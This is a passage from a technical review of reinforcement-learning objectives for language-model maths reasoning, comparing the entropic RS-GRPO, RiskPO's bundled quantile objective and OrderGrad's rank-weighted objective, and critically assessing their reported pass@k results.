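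Of the values tested, β = 2 gave the best balance. With larger values, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average reward grew more slowly. Jiang and colleagues also tried starting with a high β and lowering it during training, much as DLTV's exploration bonus fades, and tried varying β with a problem's difficulty. Neither gave a better pass@1 than a fixed β of 2.

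### Averse to low scores in a bundle

Ren and colleagues make the same criticism of GRPO but conclude that the model should concentrate on the bottom of the reward distribution. A quantile-based objective can distinguish little among rewards that are only 0 or 1, so RiskPO groups questions into bundles of five. The model writes ten solutions to each question, and the algorithm shuffles them into ten bundles, each containing one solution to each of the five questions. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers.

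Let q₁ be the score at the 20% quantile and q₂ the score at the 80% quantile. RiskPO gives the scores below q₁ one and a half times the normal weight, gives those between q₁ and q₂ the normal weight, and ignores the top fifth. In a simplified form, the advantage of a bundle with score R is

min(R, q₂) − q₂ − 0.5 (q₁ − R)⁺

and all five solutions in the bundle receive it. The first term works like return capping, while the last adds a further penalty for very low scores. If q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 4, the advantages for scores from 0 to 5 are −4.5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. One more right answer is therefore worth 1.5 in a bundle with none, and nothing in a bundle with four.

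Ren and colleagues argue that this prevents premature overconfidence. They measure confidence by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. They prove that a small update lowers entropy if the answers with high advantages are already the most probable. They assume that the model is confident at both ends of the reward distribution, because it is often confidently right on easy problems and confidently wrong on hard ones. Ignoring the top scores reinforces confident right answers less, and the extra weight on the bottom scores makes confident wrong answers less probable. Under this assumption, the RiskPO update preserves more entropy than one based on the mean.

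This argument has a gap. The entropy formula concerns different answers to a single prompt, but Ren and colleagues support their assumption with data comparing average rewards across questions. The proof also treats the reward as continuous, although each answer is either right or wrong.

### Bundles conceal which problems are hard

Ren and colleagues say that RiskPO focuses on difficult problems, as risk aversion across problems should. But its bundles do not preserve the differences between problems. Each question in a bundle is an independent draw from the training set, and the model answers it once, so the probability of a right answer is the model's average accuracy on that set. A bundle's score therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in five flips of a coin that lands heads with that probability.

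The policy that always solves one problem and never the other therefore has the same distribution of bundle scores as the policy that solves each half the time, so no objective based on these scores can distinguish them, however risk-averse. Ignoring clipping (which limits the size of updates) and errors in the estimated quantiles, the expected RiskPO update points in the same direction as an update for the mean reward. To be averse to risk across problems, an algorithm would have to apply the quantiles to each problem's success rate, which it could estimate from the ten solutions.

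Bundling removes GRPO's zero advantages. If all ten solutions to a question are wrong, they still receive different advantages, but these differences come entirely from the other four questions in each bundle, so they contain no information about which wrong solution was closest to being right.

Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version of RiskPO, which gives extra weight to the highest bundle scores. Its entropy fell sharply, and its pass@1 on the MATH benchmark stopped at 54%, while RiskPO reached 56%. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, entropy was lowest without risk-seeking. These findings are compatible because favouring high-scoring bundles is a different objective from favouring the rare right answer to a hard prompt. However, both versions of RiskPO should have the same expected direction, so the difference between them probably comes from finite samples, clipping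 or chance.

### How strong is the evidence for RiskPO?

The main experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 17,000 maths problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, RiskPO had a pass@1 of 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. RiskPO solved two more problems than DAPO on the AIME 2024 benchmark and one more on AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. These three problems account for 60% of its average lead over DAPO. Its gains over DAPO on easier maths, coding and geometry were at most one percentage point.

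On the easier maths tasks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five and 65.8% without bundling, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The gain from bundling is hard to reconcile with the explanation that RiskPO works by concentrating on hard questions, since bundling removes the distinction between hard and easy ones.

Two other changes could account for part of RiskPO's advantage over GRPO. First, Ren and colleagues' GRPO baseline divides by the standard deviation, and RiskPO does not. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this division gives each problem a weight of 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the success rate. The weight is about 10 at success rates of 1% and 99%, and 2 at 50%. Second, RiskPO calculates the correction for old samples over whole solutions instead of single tokens.

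During training, RiskPO's lead over GRPO in pass@k grew as k increased from 1 to 16. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned new ways to solve problems and did not just become more reliable on those it could already solve. But 16 attempts are too few to establish this. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time before training has a pass@16 of only 15% on it, so it would usually fail all 16 attempts at a problem it could already solve.

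### Does a gain at large k cost accuracy at k = 1?

The weight functions suggest that it can. For the entropic objective and for pass@k, F rises from 0 to 1 as the success rate rises from 0 to 1, so the average of F′ over all success rates is 1. More weight on hard problems therefore means less on easier ones. Pass@4 gives almost no weight to a problem once the model solves it 90% of the time, whereas the entropic objective at β = 2 still gives it nearly half the weight that the mean does.

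Jiang and colleagues compared RS-GRPO with algorithms that optimise pass@k directly. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the deepmath103k training set, two of these reached a pass@32 of 51.0% and 49.8%, ahead of RS-GRPO's 48.3%. But their pass@1 was about 26%, slightly below GRPO, while RS-GRPO reached 28.6%. A third algorithm, tested only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, did worse than GRPO on both measures. They attribute its rapid loss of entropy to its advantage estimates, which are never negative.

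OrderGrad, a method by Parmas and colleagues, can adjust the balance between risk-seeking and risk-averse training. It sorts the rewards in each group of K solutions and takes an average weighted by rank. Putting all the weight on the highest reward gives pass@K, or Max@K if rewards aren't binary. Putting it on the lowest ranks gives an objective similar to CVaR. ReMax's objective also favors the best of several tries, but it averages over uncertainty about the value of the learner's actions.

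OrderGrad calculates a solution's advantage by averaging the objective over all groups of K solutions that contain it and subtracting the average over all groups of K that don't. Suppose there are four solutions, K = 2 and the objective is the best reward in the group. A correct solution's advantage is 1 if it is the only correct one, 1/3 if two are correct, and 0 if three are correct, because any two of the other solutions then include a correct one.

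Parmas and colleagues' main choice, Top2@4, averages the best two rewards out of four. With right-or-wrong rewards, it gives a problem with success rate ρ a weight of 2(1 − ρ)³ + 6ρ(1 − ρ)², which is 2.0 at a success rate of 1% and 0.056 at 90%. Top2@4 therefore gives less weight than Max@4 to problems at 1%, but 14 times as much to those at 90%. Compared with Max@4, Top2@4 raised average pass@1 by 5.7 percentage points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.8 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@256 rose by 2.6 points on the first model and was about the same on the second. Compared with GRPO, Top2@4 raised pass@256 by 9.2 points on the first model and 2.2 on the second.

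When Parmas and colleagues increased K from 4 to 6 on Qwen3-4B-Base while still averaging the best two, pass@1 fell and pass@256 rose. Despite this trade-off, one algorithm can sometimes improve on another at both low and high k. Top2@4 improved on Max@4 at both on Qwen3-4B-Base, and RS-GRPO improved on GRPO at k = 1 and k = 32 in most of its runs.

OrderGrad can also seek high rewards on one measure while limiting bad outcomes on another. In a further experiment, Parmas and colleagues rewarded correctness in the best two of four solutions and penalised length in the longest two. This eliminated extremely long solutions and kept pass@k close to that of Top2@4. GRPO with a length penalty on every solution performed poorly, and its outputs collapsed.
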